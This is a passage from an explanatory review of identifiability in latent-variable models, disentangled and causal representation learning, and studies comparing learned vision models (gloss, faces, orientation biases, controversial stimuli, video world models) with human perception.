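Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, illustrate the problem with a simulated coin. A computer draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports "heads" if the number is positive. Anyone who watches enough tosses can learn the probability of heads, but that probability depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same probability of heads as a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20, so no number of tosses can distinguish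 them. Parameters are identifiable if different values always lead to different distributions of data, which is true here of the ratio but not of μ or σ separately.

### Size and brightness, rotated

A small example shows why the variational autoencoder's axes are arbitrary. Imagine a set of pictures of a disc that varies only in size, s, and brightness, b. Both are in standard units, so each is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A renderer f turns the pair into an image. Now define two new variables:

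u = (s + b)/√2

v = (b − s)/√2

This rotates the plane of size and brightness by 45 degrees. Size and brightness can be recovered exactly, as s = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2. A second renderer can therefore compute s and b from u and v and then apply f, which gives exactly the same picture.

The new variables also have the right prior. The probability density of a pair (s, b) depends only on s² + b², and u² + v² always has the same value. So u and v are also independent draws from the standard bell curve. The same holds for a list z of any length and any rotation R:

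z′ = Rz

f′(z′) = f(R⁻¹z′) = f(R⁻¹Rz) = f(z)

Both models assign every image the same probability, so more images or a larger network would not help to choose between them. But their variables describe the same discs quite differently:

| Disc | s | b | u | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, average brightness | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Average size, bright | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Large and bright | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

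Raising u makes the disc larger and brighter, and raising v makes it smaller and brighter. Changing only the size requires adjusting both. People given sliders for u and v would probably struggle to name them, much as Ross and colleagues' participants did with the plain autoencoder.

### Independence is not enough

Statisticians have long known this problem as factor rotation. For linear models, independent component analysis (ICA) solves it by assuming that the latent variables are independent and not normally distributed. Suppose size and brightness are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that the possible pairs fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which an extreme value of u forces v to be near zero. This dependence rules out u and v as the original variables. Linear ICA recovers the original variables except for their order, sign and scale.

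Images, however, are not linear functions of their causes. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a 1952 construction by Darmois which shows that, in the nonlinear case, independence is not enough to identify the true causes. Given any two quantities, such as children's ages and heights, one can replace each height with its percentile among children of the same age. Every age group then has the same distribution of percentiles, so the percentile is independent of age. This works even if the first quantity is an arbitrary mixture of the true causes. One can then stretch both variables to have any distribution.

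Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the construction slightly in 1999. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution of the nonlinear problem as "highly non-unique" and says the 1999 paper also proposed a restriction that makes it unique.

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem in learning disentangled representations, in which each latent variable corresponds to one factor of variation, such as size. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that any set of two or more independent, continuous latent variables has infinitely many alternative sets with the same distribution, in which every new variable depends on every old one. For the square of sizes and brightnesses, one can build an alternative by stretching each variable into a bell curve,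 rotating the pair, and squashing the results back into the square. A neural network can undo the stretching, which a linear renderer could not do.

The theorem covers arbitrary renderers, but real images might have some structure that existing methods happen to exploit. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven data sets of simple objects. For each variant and data set, they used six strengths of the term that encourages disentanglement and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. All 12,600 models had the same architecture and ten latent variables.

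The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. The same program trained on the same images could therefore learn much better or worse variables depending on the seed.

Luck would matter less if researchers could identify the good runs, but all six disentanglement scores require knowledge of the true factors. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably identify them. Settings that had done well on one data set did at least as well as a random choice on another only 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% if the disentanglement score also changed. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the scores can differ on what counts as disentangled.

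Locatello and colleagues also found no sign that models with higher disentanglement scores needed fewer examples to learn later tasks. This is weak evidence against the usefulness of disentanglement, because few of their models achieved it reliably.

### Watching the disc at different times

The rotation argument fails if the learner has the right kind of extra information. Suppose every picture comes with a label, "morning" or "evening". In the morning, size and brightness both have a standard deviation of 1. In the evening, brightness varies twice as much. The covariance of the rotated variables is

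cov(u, v) = (var(b) − var(s))/2

which is 0 in the morning but (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the evening, a correlation of 0.6. Size and brightness are independent at both times, while u and v are independent only in the morning. A learner that looks for variables that are independent at both times will reject u and v.

*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) proved that a model can also recover the true latent variables with a nonlinear renderer, given an extra observation such as a time, a class label or almost anything else. The latent variables must be independent given that observation, their distributions must vary enough across its values, and the renderer must never turn two different lists of latent values into the same image. For five latent variables whose means and spreads both change, the extra observation must take at least 11 suitably different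 values. The model then recovers each latent variable, though possibly in a different order and with its scale stretched.

If the evening only made discs brighter on average, without changing how much their brightness varied, u and v would remain independent and the data still couldn't rule out the rotation. Khemakhem and colleagues proved that the same holds for Gaussian variables in general.

In a test with simulated data, they mixed five sources with a neural network and gave their model the label of each of 40 segments. The recovered variables had an average correlation of over 95% with the true sources, while an ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed. The simulation met the theory's assumptions by design, so this confirms that the method can work but not that photographs meet those assumptions. (Khemakhem and colleagues also withdrew a claim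 about discrete data after finding an error in the proof.)

Video can provide extra information without labels. If brightness flickers while size changes slowly, u at one moment is correlated with v a moment earlier, even though size and brightness are independent across time. The learner may not need a renderer to use such clues. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) proposed training a network to distinguish real pairs of data and extra information from pairs with the extra information shuffled. They proved that, under suitable assumptions, this discriminative task also recovers the latent variables.

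### Intervening on the causes

True causes are often not independent. Suppose a flower opens wider in bright light. Photographs would show that wide flowers tend to be brightly lit, but the joint probability can be written in two ways:

p(light) p(width | light) = p(width) p(light | width)

The photographs alone don't show whether the light affects the flower or the flower affects the light. If shading the flower makes it close, but tying it open doesn't change the light, then the light affects the flower.

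Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, review attempts to learn latent variables and the causal links between them at the same time. They cite a 2023 proof by Squires and colleagues that, even with a linear renderer, one cannot recover the links in general without at least one intervention on each latent variable. Buchholz and colleagues proved in the same year that such interventions are enough for a nonlinear renderer if the latent variables are Gaussian and affect one another linearly. Each intervention must cut a single variable off from its usual causes.

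This requirement is realistic in genetics, where researchers can switch genes on or off one at a time. A robot that moves lamps and objects could collect similar data, but someone who trains a network on photographs from the web usually doesn't have it.

### Restricting the renderer

One can also restrict how the latent variables affect the data. Moran and Aragam describe "anchor features", observed quantities that each depend on only one latent variable. In a linear model with two anchors for each latent variable, rotating the variables would destroy this pattern of anchors, and similar results exist for nonlinear models. The assumption is plausible for genes, some of which may each take part in only one biological process. It doesn't suit the disc, where size has no anchor because the pixels near the edge also depend on brightness.

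The disc does roughly satisfy a different condition, orthogonality. Making it brighter mainly changes pixels inside it, while making it larger mainly changes pixels at its edge. The two lists of pixel differences are therefore almost orthogonal, meaning that their pixel-by-pixel products sum to nearly zero. Changing either u or v affects both the inside and the edge, so these changes are generally not orthogonal.

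In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) define factors as separate when their effects are orthogonal. They prove that this definition makes the factors identifiable without labels, even if the factors are statistically dependent, provided that every combination of their values can occur and some technical conditions hold. Their version for independent factors allows at most one to be Gaussian. They suggest that ordinary variational autoencoders sometimes disentangle factors because their training implicitly favours orthogonal effects.

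The condition about combinations is needed because more than one set of variables can have orthogonal effects. One can describe a ball's position on a rectangular field by its distances along two sides, or by its distance and direction from a fixed point. The variables in both descriptions have orthogonal effects on position, but only the first description allows every combination of values within the field. On the bend of a running track, the condition would instead select distance and direction, because every combination of those is possible there. The recovered variables therefore depend partly on where the ball went.

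This is better described as an example of the kind of assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary for disentanglement without labels, though Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the claim that such disentanglement is impossible. Requiring orthogonality also rules out some real causes. For the grey patch, raising the illumination and raising the reflectance brighten the same pixels, so their effects are far from orthogonal.

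### A penguin in the desert

Another way to restrict the renderer is to build images object by object. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2026), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, asked whether this helps a model recognise familiar things in new combinations, such as a penguin in the desert when the model has only seen penguins in snow. They divided the latent variables into "slots", one for each animal or background, and assumed that slots interact only in limited ways.

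In the simplest version that allows any interaction, each pixel is a sum of contributions from the slots. Suppose a pixel has the value 5 for a penguin in snow, 6 for a camel in snow and 3 for a camel in the desert. Replacing snow with desert lowers the value by 3 whatever the animal, so the pixel must be 2 for a penguin in the desert, even though that combination was never seen. The full theory also allows slots to interact through polynomials.

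A designer can build this restriction into a decoder. In the simplest version, the effect of changing one slot must not depend on any other slot:

∂²f / ∂zₖ∂zₗ = 0 for any two slots k and l

The designer can choose an architecture that guarantees the decoder follows this rule, or penalise the decoder for breaking it. The rule is the same for every data set and applies to unseen combinations as well as seen ones.

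An encoder has to invert the generator, mapping an image to slots. Brady and colleagues proved that if an image contained only as many numbers as there are latent variables, the inverse would have a similar structure that one could impose everywhere. Real images contain far more numbers. With d latent variables and at least d³ numbers per image, a correct encoder can have almost any slopes, and any curvature, at a given image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so this result applies to as many as 53 latent variables.

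Some structure remains, but only along the directions in which real images vary. For a penguin in the desert, the designer would have to know those directions before seeing any such image. Encoders may still learn to handle new combinations, but the designer has no practical way to write the required restriction into them beforehand.

### Tests with 32 animals

Brady and colleagues tested the theory on 43,520 computer-generated images of one or two animals, with 32 kinds of animal, ten backgrounds and five colours or textures. They trained models on some combinations and tested them on others. An answer counted as correct only if the model got both animals and the background right. All the encoders below scored at least 99.8% on familiar combinations, but their scores on new ones varied enormously:

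| New combination | Slot Attention encoder, trained with labels | Transformer encoder, trained with labels | Transformer encoder, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 0.002% | 0.008% | 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 53.2% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Animal and animal | 98.0% | 95.9% | 99.9% |

The first score means less than one correct answer in 32,000 images. The encoders probably learned to use the background as a clue to the animal, which works until the pairings change. The high scores in the last row fit the theory. The animals never covered one another, so each pixel depended on a single slot, and in that special case the inverse is also simple.

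The encoder trained without labels was trained together with a decoder, as in a variational autoencoder. Brady and colleagues still count it as non-generative for new combinations, because it wasn't trained to invert the decoder on them. They tried two ways to invert the decoder on new combinations. In "replay", they shuffled slots from the training images, rendered the new combinations, and trained the encoder to recover the slots. Cusimano and colleagues had trained their auditory network on samples from a generative model for much the same reason. In "search", they used analysis by synthesis, starting from the encoder's answer and adjusting the slots step by step.

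With replay, accuracy on new backgrounds reached 83.4% without additional real images, and search raised it further. Search also helped with new textures, but replay was impossible there because each slot contained a whole animal, including its texture. The designers' choice of what a slot represents determined which new combinations the model could generate.

The strict form of the restriction mattered less than the theory might suggest. A more flexible decoder that still had slots reached 78.5% with replay. A decoder without slots gained much less from search than one with slots, but its architecture also differed in other ways.

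Encoders could also improve without inverting a decoder. Those that started from networks trained on large image collections did much better on new combinations, and more pretraining generally helped. It therefore seems that generation isn't required if enough data is available, but that it can save a lot of data when the decoder has suitable structure.

Using a decoder and search takes more computation than using an encoder alone. For a batch of 32 images, a training step took about 55 milliseconds with an encoder alone and 366 with a decoder as well. Search took about 215 milliseconds per step for 750 steps, or roughly five seconds per image. The search also relied partly on labels, because it favoured slots that a classifier trained on labelled images could recognise with confidence. Brady and colleagues acknowledge that heavy occlusion, complex shadows and reflections may violate their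 assumptions, and their scenes are much simpler than a real street.

### Identified variables without names

None of these methods recovers the true causes from images alone. Each also needs a renderer restricted by its designer, data that include times, labels or interventions, or a training task that exploits such information. If the added assumption is wrong, a model may fit the images perfectly and still recover the wrong variables. A model trained only to predict may not need to separate the causes, since the smallest summary sufficient for prediction could merge them.

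Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantees typically apply to an ideal learner with unlimited data. Moran and Aragam list open problems, including how much data these methods need, what happens when an assumption is slightly wrong, and how to judge the result when nobody knows the true variables. Training can also get stuck before it reaches the guaranteed solution.

A successful method also returns variables without names. It might recover brightness as the seventh number in a list, on a stretched scale where low values mean bright. Brady and colleagues' theory guarantees even less within a slot. A model can separate the penguin from the desert, but the numbers in the penguin's slot may mix its pose with its colour.

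Moran and Aragam therefore treat identifiability as necessary for reliable estimation but not sufficient for interpretability. For example, principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, finds well-defined variables that often have no clear meaning. Even a familiar word such as "size" can mean physical size, file size or population size. A person has to test the seventh number in the renderer before calling it "brightness", as with the pitch variable G0034.

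## When a learned model perceives as people do, what has been explained?

Like a learned model, the human visual system acquired whatever it represents about light and surfaces without being given a list of named variables. It did so through evolution and experience, from unlabeled images. A network trained on similar images might therefore learn similar variables, though the images alone do not guarantee it.

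Researchers test this idea by comparing networks with people. People's errors are especially useful because two systems that make the same unusual mistakes probably have something in common, whereas two systems can be right for very different reasons.

### Gloss learned from pixels

How glossy a surface looks depends on its shape and lighting as well as its material. Bumpy surfaces, for instance, tend to look glossier than flatter ones made of the same material. In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) asked whether a network trained on images without gloss labels would make such errors.

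The training set was 10,000 rendered images of bumpy surfaces, about half of them glossy and half nearly matte, with colour, lighting and bump depth varied independently. Ten copies of a PixelVAE, a relative of the variational autoencoder, learned to compress each image into ten numbers and to predict its pixels one at a time. For comparison, ten copies of a supervised network, which also had a layer of ten numbers, learned to label the same images "high gloss" or "low gloss".

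Storrs and colleagues got gloss ratings from each type of network by training a linear probe, which finds the flat boundary that best separates glossy from matte images in the space of the ten numbers. They used an image's distance from that boundary as its predicted gloss. The probe classified new images correctly 99.3% of the time with the unsupervised networks and 99.4% with the supervised ones, so gloss was about equally decodable from both.

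Twenty people rated the gloss of 50 new images. The unsupervised networks accounted for 84% of the variance in the ratings, and the supervised networks for 40%. The surfaces' true reflectance accounted for 73%, so it predicted the ratings less well than the unsupervised networks did.

In a harder test, people compared surfaces of identical material whose bumps grew deeper over seven steps. They usually judged deeper bumps to be glossier, but in 7 of 20 sequences the intermediate ones looked glossiest. The unsupervised networks correctly predicted which pattern would occur in 18 of the 20 sequences, with a median R² of 0.71. The supervised networks had a median R² of −1.45, much worse than guessing the average every time. Storrs and colleagues had deliberately chosen sequences on which the two kinds of network disagreed, which makes the comparison more decisive but probably makes the gap larger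 than it would be for randomly chosen surfaces.

Like people, the supervised networks assigned different gloss to identical materials, but they did so in different cases, so being too accurate does not explain their failure.

The researchers also moved the code in the "glossy" direction and generated new images, which observers ranked for gloss in nearly the intended order. Gloss is therefore at least partly editable, although observers did not judge whether the shape or lighting had changed too. The code's ten numbers together predicted gloss much better than the best one alone, so no single number represented it.

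The networks also missed an important relation between highlights and shape. On a real surface, the shape determines where the highlights fall. If someone slides the highlights sideways so that they no longer fit the shape, people stop seeing them as reflections, but the networks' predicted gloss did not measurably change (p = 0.88).

### Single latents and single neurons

A network could match people's judgements while representing the world along different axes, like the rotated variables that mixed a disc's size with its brightness. *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons* (Higgins, Chang and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared individual latent variables with individual neurons.

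One study used recordings from 159 neurons in a face-selective area of two macaques' brains, taken while the animals looked at 2,100 photographs of faces. Its main model was a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder that multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by a factor β, which encourages each latent variable to control one feature of the image. The model learned from mirror images of the same photographs.

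For each neuron, the researchers predicted its activity from all the latent variables and checked whether one variable had most of the weight in the prediction. By this measure, the β-VAE matched the neurons better than every other model compared (p < 0.01), including an ordinary variational autoencoder, a network trained to recognise faces, and the Active Appearance Model, a largely handcrafted description of faces. The β-VAE scored about as well as similarly sized samples of the neurons themselves. The match became much worse when the researchers replaced the neurons' responses with random mixtures of them, so it depended on the neurons' own axes.

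They also trained 400 β-VAEs with different settings. The better a model separated its latent variables, the better it matched the neurons (r = 0.96). This is consistent with the proof that images alone cannot determine the axes, because the training method and the choice of photographs also favour some axes. The photographs showed frontal, cropped, normally lit faces without strong expressions. But the neurons provide evidence from outside the training data that a brain uses some of the same axes.

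Despite the match, the variables did not have clear names. In one test, 300 people saw how each of the β-VAE's 11 useful latent variables changed a face and chose from 17 labels. On average, 32% chose the most popular label, compared with 12% expected by chance, and agreement ranged from 11% to 71%. The β-VAE also captured only some of the ways faces vary, and the full handcrafted model explained more of the neurons' combined activity. In a later study of human brain scans, *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles*, Soulos and Isik (2024) found that raters could interpret most of their model's latent dimensions, which also predicted brain activity well.

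### Biases without a written prior

People's judgements of orientation show two opposite biases. When an image is noisy, people tend to see stripes as closer to vertical or horizontal than they really are, because those orientations are common. When the uncertainty comes from inside the observer, for example because the image appeared briefly, they tend to see the stripes as further from those axes. Bayesian models can reproduce both biases, but someone usually has to specify the prior by hand.

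Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*, trained a system on 20,000 small images of stripes, mostly close to vertical or horizontal, with varying amounts of noise. As in an autoencoder, an encoder turned each image into a code of five numbers, and a decoder, called the generator, turned codes into images. A third network, the discriminator, was trained to distinguish real images paired with their codes from generated images paired with the codes that produced them. The encoder and generator were trained to make these pairs hard for the discriminator to tell apart, and also to reconstruct the original images.

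With noisy images, the reconstructions moved towards vertical and horizontal, as people's judgements do. The encoder also gave common orientations more room in its code, and this explains the opposite bias. Suppose the true angle is 27° from horizontal, and each degree takes up two units of the code on the side nearer horizontal but only one unit on the other side. An internal error of ten units then changes the estimate to 22° in one direction or 37° in the other. If both errors are equally likely, the average estimate is 29.5°, which is further from horizontal than the truth. (These numbers are invented, but the trained code was unevenly spaced in this way.)

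Jeon and colleagues describe these biases as emerging without handcrafted priors. The network was given no such prior, but the researchers chose how often each orientation appeared in training, which plays much the same role. They also added the internal noise artificially and chose the loss function that turned the noisy results into an estimate. The choice of loss function matters because raising the error to a higher power made the bias steeper, and Hahn and colleagues had shown that a loss function and a prior can easily substitute for each other. Because the comparison with human data was only qualitative, the study shows that learning can produce such biases but not that it produces them in people.

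### Images on which models disagree

Most good models agree with people, and with one another, about ordinary pictures. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead created images on which two models disagreed. In its simplest form, their score for an image x is

controversy = min{ p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x) }

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that model A assigns to the image being a 7. If model A is 90% sure of a 7 and model B is 80% sure of a 3, the score is 0.8. Starting from random noise, a program adjusts the pixels to raise the score. People then judge the result. If they see a 7, this counts against model B, and if they see no digit at all, it counts against both.

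In the first experiment, 30 people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. The best of nine models used a form of analysis by synthesis. It had a separate variational autoencoder for each digit and chose the digit whose autoencoder best explained the image. Pairs of purely discriminative models, by contrast, often detected different digits in images that looked meaningless to people.

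The second experiment used small colour pictures of animals and vehicles, which are harder to model. The best of the seven models was a hybrid, trained both to classify images and to assign high probability to realistic ones. It did better than a discriminative network with the same architecture. This suggests that the training goal mattered, but the hybrid also refined each image in 20 steps before classifying it, which may have contributed.

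Every model fell significantly short of the noise ceiling, meaning that the average answer of the other participants predicted a person's judgements better than any model did. On ordinary digits and pictures, some discriminative models predicted people's judgements better than the winners did. Golan and colleagues concluded that human recognition may include some generative inference, but that none of their models was equivalent to it.

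### Stricter comparisons in 2026

Models that differ in their training goal usually differ in other ways too. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the architecture and data fixed on each task and trained hybrids with a varying balance between two goals:

log p(x, y) = log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The first term on the right rewards a network for labelling image x correctly as y, and the second for learning which images are probable. The researchers trained 11 versions, from purely discriminative to purely generative, and compared them with people on six benchmarks, including the gloss judgements of Storrs and colleagues. An intermediate version matched people best on every benchmark. That alone is not very surprising, because nine of the 11 evenly spaced settings are intermediate. If the balance made no difference and the benchmarks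 were independent, an intermediate setting would come out best on all six about 30% of the time. More convincingly, the best settings often clustered near an equal balance.

Training goals can also be hard to tell apart. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, trained six networks with the same basic architecture and asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces by how different the two faces looked. One network learned inverse rendering, which means recovering the shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting used to render a synthetic face. Others learned to identify people, reconstruct images or classify objects. With randomly chosen synthetic faces seen from the front, all six did about equally well. Pairs chosen to make the networks disagree separated them, but the winner depended on the faces:

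| Faces shown | Training goals that matched people best |
|---|---|
| Synthetic, from different angles | Inverse rendering; reconstructing photographs |
| Photorealistic | Identifying people in photographs |
| All conditions combined | Inverse rendering; identifying people in photographs; classifying objects |

The three goals in the last row were statistically indistinguishable, and all the networks fell well short of the noise ceiling. Networks trained on photographs usually did better than their counterparts trained on synthetic faces. The layer that best matched people changed with the type of face, so the researchers could not identify any one layer with the representation people use.

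Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 photograph-like images of objects on which pairs of classifiers disagreed. The four classifiers were robust, meaning they had learned to give stable answers when someone slightly alters an image, a property that some researchers had linked to more human-like vision. Sixty people chose between the two models' labels, and each model agreed with them between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be 50%, because each choice matched only one of the two models, but a single model could have matched most of the choices it was involved in, and none did. Agreement is measured more fairly with 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

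Greater accuracy does not necessarily make a model perceive more as people do. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya, 2026) compared how 45 vision models group colours, marks and shapes, and found that several leading commercial models were much less like people than one would expect from their benchmark scores.

### Explaining why without explaining how

A successful match is most informative when researchers also show what makes it fail. Storrs and colleagues trained networks with two goals on the same images, and only the unsupervised networks made human-like errors. When they retrained the unsupervised network on surfaces with other shapes and lighting, its predictions stayed similar. These results support the claim that people misjudge gloss because their visual systems learned to summarise and predict images, which separates material from shape and lighting only imperfectly. The claim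 would be stronger if the two kinds of network had shared an architecture, but it does explain why the errors occur.

It explains much less about how they occur. The probe finds a direction in the ten numbers that separates glossy from matte images, but it doesn't show how the network calculates those numbers. The researchers found that the network was sensitive to the size, contrast and sharpness of highlights, but most of the calculation remains unexplained. A quite different calculation might give similar answers.

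In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks* (2026), Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues, including Storrs and Fleming, found a much simpler calculation that also predicts people's gloss judgements fairly well. They collected judgements from 295 people on 3,888 images and trained networks directly on those judgements. The smallest network slid a single filter, 15 pixels square, across the image, and its output depended only on the filter's strongest response. Its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.65, about 75% of the ceiling set by agreement between people. A much larger network trained to estimate the true reflectance reached about 0.9 on that task, but its estimates correlated with people's judgements at less than 0.5.

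One can interpret the filter by looking at it. It has a bright, yellowish spot with a darker, bluish surround, crossed by one or two diagonal ridges. It responds to highlights, whose colours in daylight scenes follow the same pattern. When the researchers rotated the colours of the lighting in the training images, the filter's colours rotated too. The filter also classified 92% of 185 photographs of real materials correctly as glossy or matte, compared with 72% for a larger, three-layer network.

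The two gloss studies therefore explain different things. The filter shows what kind of image feature could support people's judgements, but it cannot explain why people make those judgements, because it learned from them. The unsupervised network offers a reason why people make them, but its mechanism is not readable. Morimoto and colleagues warn against concluding that the brain contains a "gloss detector" like their filter.

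The lack of a readable mechanism matters most when a model needs repair. When the auditory scene model split the sound of chalk into taps and scrapes, its written structure showed which kind of source was missing. Storrs and colleagues suspect that their network ignored misplaced highlights because its training images contained too little information about three-dimensional shape, and they suggest adding motion or a second viewpoint. That is a sensible guess about the data, but nothing in the network points to it. The single filter makes the guess look less certain. Its predicted gloss generally fell when the researchers moved the highlights, although it has no explicit representation of shape. (Rotating the highlights raised its prediction for about 20% of the images, so it does not fully solve the problem.)

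### Is a training goal explanation enough?

One can reply that we should not have to name a learned model's variables, because the training goal already answers Marr's question of what a system computes and why. Biologists reason similarly when they say that a moth is brown because birds eat moths that stand out. That explanation can be right even if nobody knows which genes make the pigment.

For an evolved system, this may be the better kind of explanation. A Bayesian model can show that a bias follows from a certain prior without explaining where the prior came from. Storrs and colleagues point out that brains never had access to the true reflectance of a surface, so they could not have learned from correct labels as a supervised network does. Learning to compress and predict images requires only the images. This learning need not happen within one lifetime. Simple unsupervised models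 predict how cells early in the visual system respond, and those response patterns seem to be present in macaques at birth.

This reply is convincing about the form of the explanation, but the evidence for any particular training goal is weaker. Brains do not predict the red, green and blue values of pixels, as Storrs and colleagues acknowledge, so the models' training goal can only stand in for something more general. The three best goals for faces also fit people's judgements equally well, just as two observers with different priors could give identical answers about a flashing dot. To choose between goals, researchers need images for which the models' predictions differ, so that they can compare the predicted errors with people's.

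In some cases, a hand-specified model still matches people better than a learned one. In *3D Shape Perception Integrates Intuitive Physics and Analysis-by-Synthesis*, Yildirim, Siegel and colleagues (2023) showed people an object completely covered by a cloth and asked which of two uncovered objects it was. In half of the 120 trials, the two objects belonged to the same category, such as two different chairs. Standard deep networks did no better than chance on these harder trials, and extensive special training helped little.

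The model that best matched people's accuracy and response times used analysis by synthesis, simulating how cloth would fall over each proposed object. It was also the only model whose performance correlated significantly with people's on the harder trials. However, its simulator used the same cloth and rendering settings that had produced the test images, an advantage that people lack. The model also relied partly on learning, since it compared its renderings with the image using features from a trained network.

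## Do video models contain the variables of a physics engine?

The cloth simulation of Yildirim and colleagues fits a wider theory of how people understand physical scenes. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* (Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum, 2013) proposed that people have an "intuitive physics engine", much like the software that moves objects in video games. Such an engine stores each object's shape, position, velocity and mass, and repeatedly applies simple rules of mechanics to find where everything will be a moment later. This fairly small set of variables describes the scene and can be used to answer many different questions about it.

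To test the theory, Battaglia and colleagues showed people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked whether each would fall. Their model ran a physics program many times on each tower. Each run shifted the blocks slightly at random, to represent uncertainty about their positions, and could add a small push. The model's prediction was the average share of blocks that fell, and it correlated with people's judgements at 0.92. Without the random shifts and pushes, the program gave the physically correct answer, but its correlation with people's judgements was only 0.64. One tower was delicately balanced but would have stood, and both the model and the participants predicted that it would fall.

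With the same settings, the simulations also predicted which way people thought a tower would fall, to within 45 degrees for 89% of the towers. When some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, a version of the model that ignored mass matched people's judgments less well (0.63, against 0.80 for the full model). An alternative model that combined features such as the number and height of the blocks did worse in every experiment.

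On the opposing view, people use shortcuts that each suit one kind of question, such as expecting tall towers to fall. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports three experiments that are hard to reconcile with simulation. In one, people rated two events together as more probable than one of them alone. Someone who counts simulated outcomes should not do this systematically, because every run that contains both events also contains each of them. People also lost track of which object was which and predicted events in the wrong order.

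The two views are partly compatible. Battaglia and colleagues estimated that people base a judgement on only about three to seven simulations, and found that they may use shortcuts when simulating would take too long. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* points out that sufficiently general rules could be as flexible as simulation, so people's answers may not show which they use. Researchers cannot read a person's variables directly, but they can record every number inside a trained network.

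### A jump one third of the way in

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) looked for the variables of a physics engine in two kinds of video encoder. V-JEPA 2, tested in three sizes, learned to predict an encoding of the hidden parts of a video. VideoMAE-v2 learned to fill in the missing pixels themselves, but only its encoder remains after training.

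These encoders cut a video into patches, each 16 pixels square and two frames long, and pass them through a stack of layers. The large V-JEPA 2 has 24 layers, and each layer produces 1,024 numbers for every patch. Joseph and colleagues left the network unchanged, averaged each layer's numbers over all the patches, and trained a separate linear probe on each layer's averages. Comparing the probes shows at which layer a quantity becomes decodable. The researchers also trained more flexible probes that kept the patches separate.

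Joseph and colleagues first tested physical plausibility, using matched pairs of computer-generated videos from a test called IntPhys. In the impossible version of each pair, an object might vanish, change shape or suddenly reverse its path. Probes on the early layers of V-JEPA 2 were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. About a third of the way through the network, in a region they call the "Physics Emergence Zone", accuracy jumped to between 85% and 95% in all three sizes of the model. It peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar jump, but the smaller ones did not reliably show one.

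To find out which quantities appear there, they made 392 overhead videos of a ball rolling across a floor in eight directions and at seven speeds. Speed was decodable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably decodable only at the jump, possibly because a network can detect how much a picture changes between frames without detecting which way things moved.

A probe could find the direction of motion from the object's position at the first time step alone if starting position predicted direction in the test videos. In *V-JEPA-LM* (2026), Joseph and colleagues guarded against this by choosing random starting positions for every combination of direction and speed.

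The name "Physics Emergence Zone" may be too specific. Probes for recognising photographs, counting objects and classifying everyday actions showed no such jump, but a probe for detecting shuffled frames did. The jump therefore seems to mark the point where the network starts to combine information over time, which is necessary for physics but also for other tasks.

### Does plausibility reuse direction?

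A physics engine uses an object's velocity for many purposes. If the encoder did the same, the activity that represents plausibility might overlap with the activity that represents direction. A linear probe reads activity along certain axes in a space of 1,024 dimensions. Joseph and colleagues collected the axes for direction and plausibility, and found that only 7% to 13% of the plausibility set lay within the direction set. For speed and plausibility, the overlap was about 3% or less.

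Unrelated sets of axes overlap by chance. If the direction axes span k of the d dimensions, they capture k/d of an unrelated axis on average. In layer 8, k was 136 and d was 1,024, so the overlap between direction and plausibility expected by chance is 13.3%. The measured overlap was 12.9%, which is no more than chance, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that the network does not reuse direction to represent plausibility.

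The measurement does not fully support this conclusion. A hand-written physics engine would also store an object's velocity in one place and the verdict "impossible" in another, even if it had used the velocity to reach the verdict. A probe for the verdict would find only the second. Many of the test videos can also be judged without knowing the direction of motion, because an object that vanishes or changes shape is behaving impossibly whichever way it was moving.

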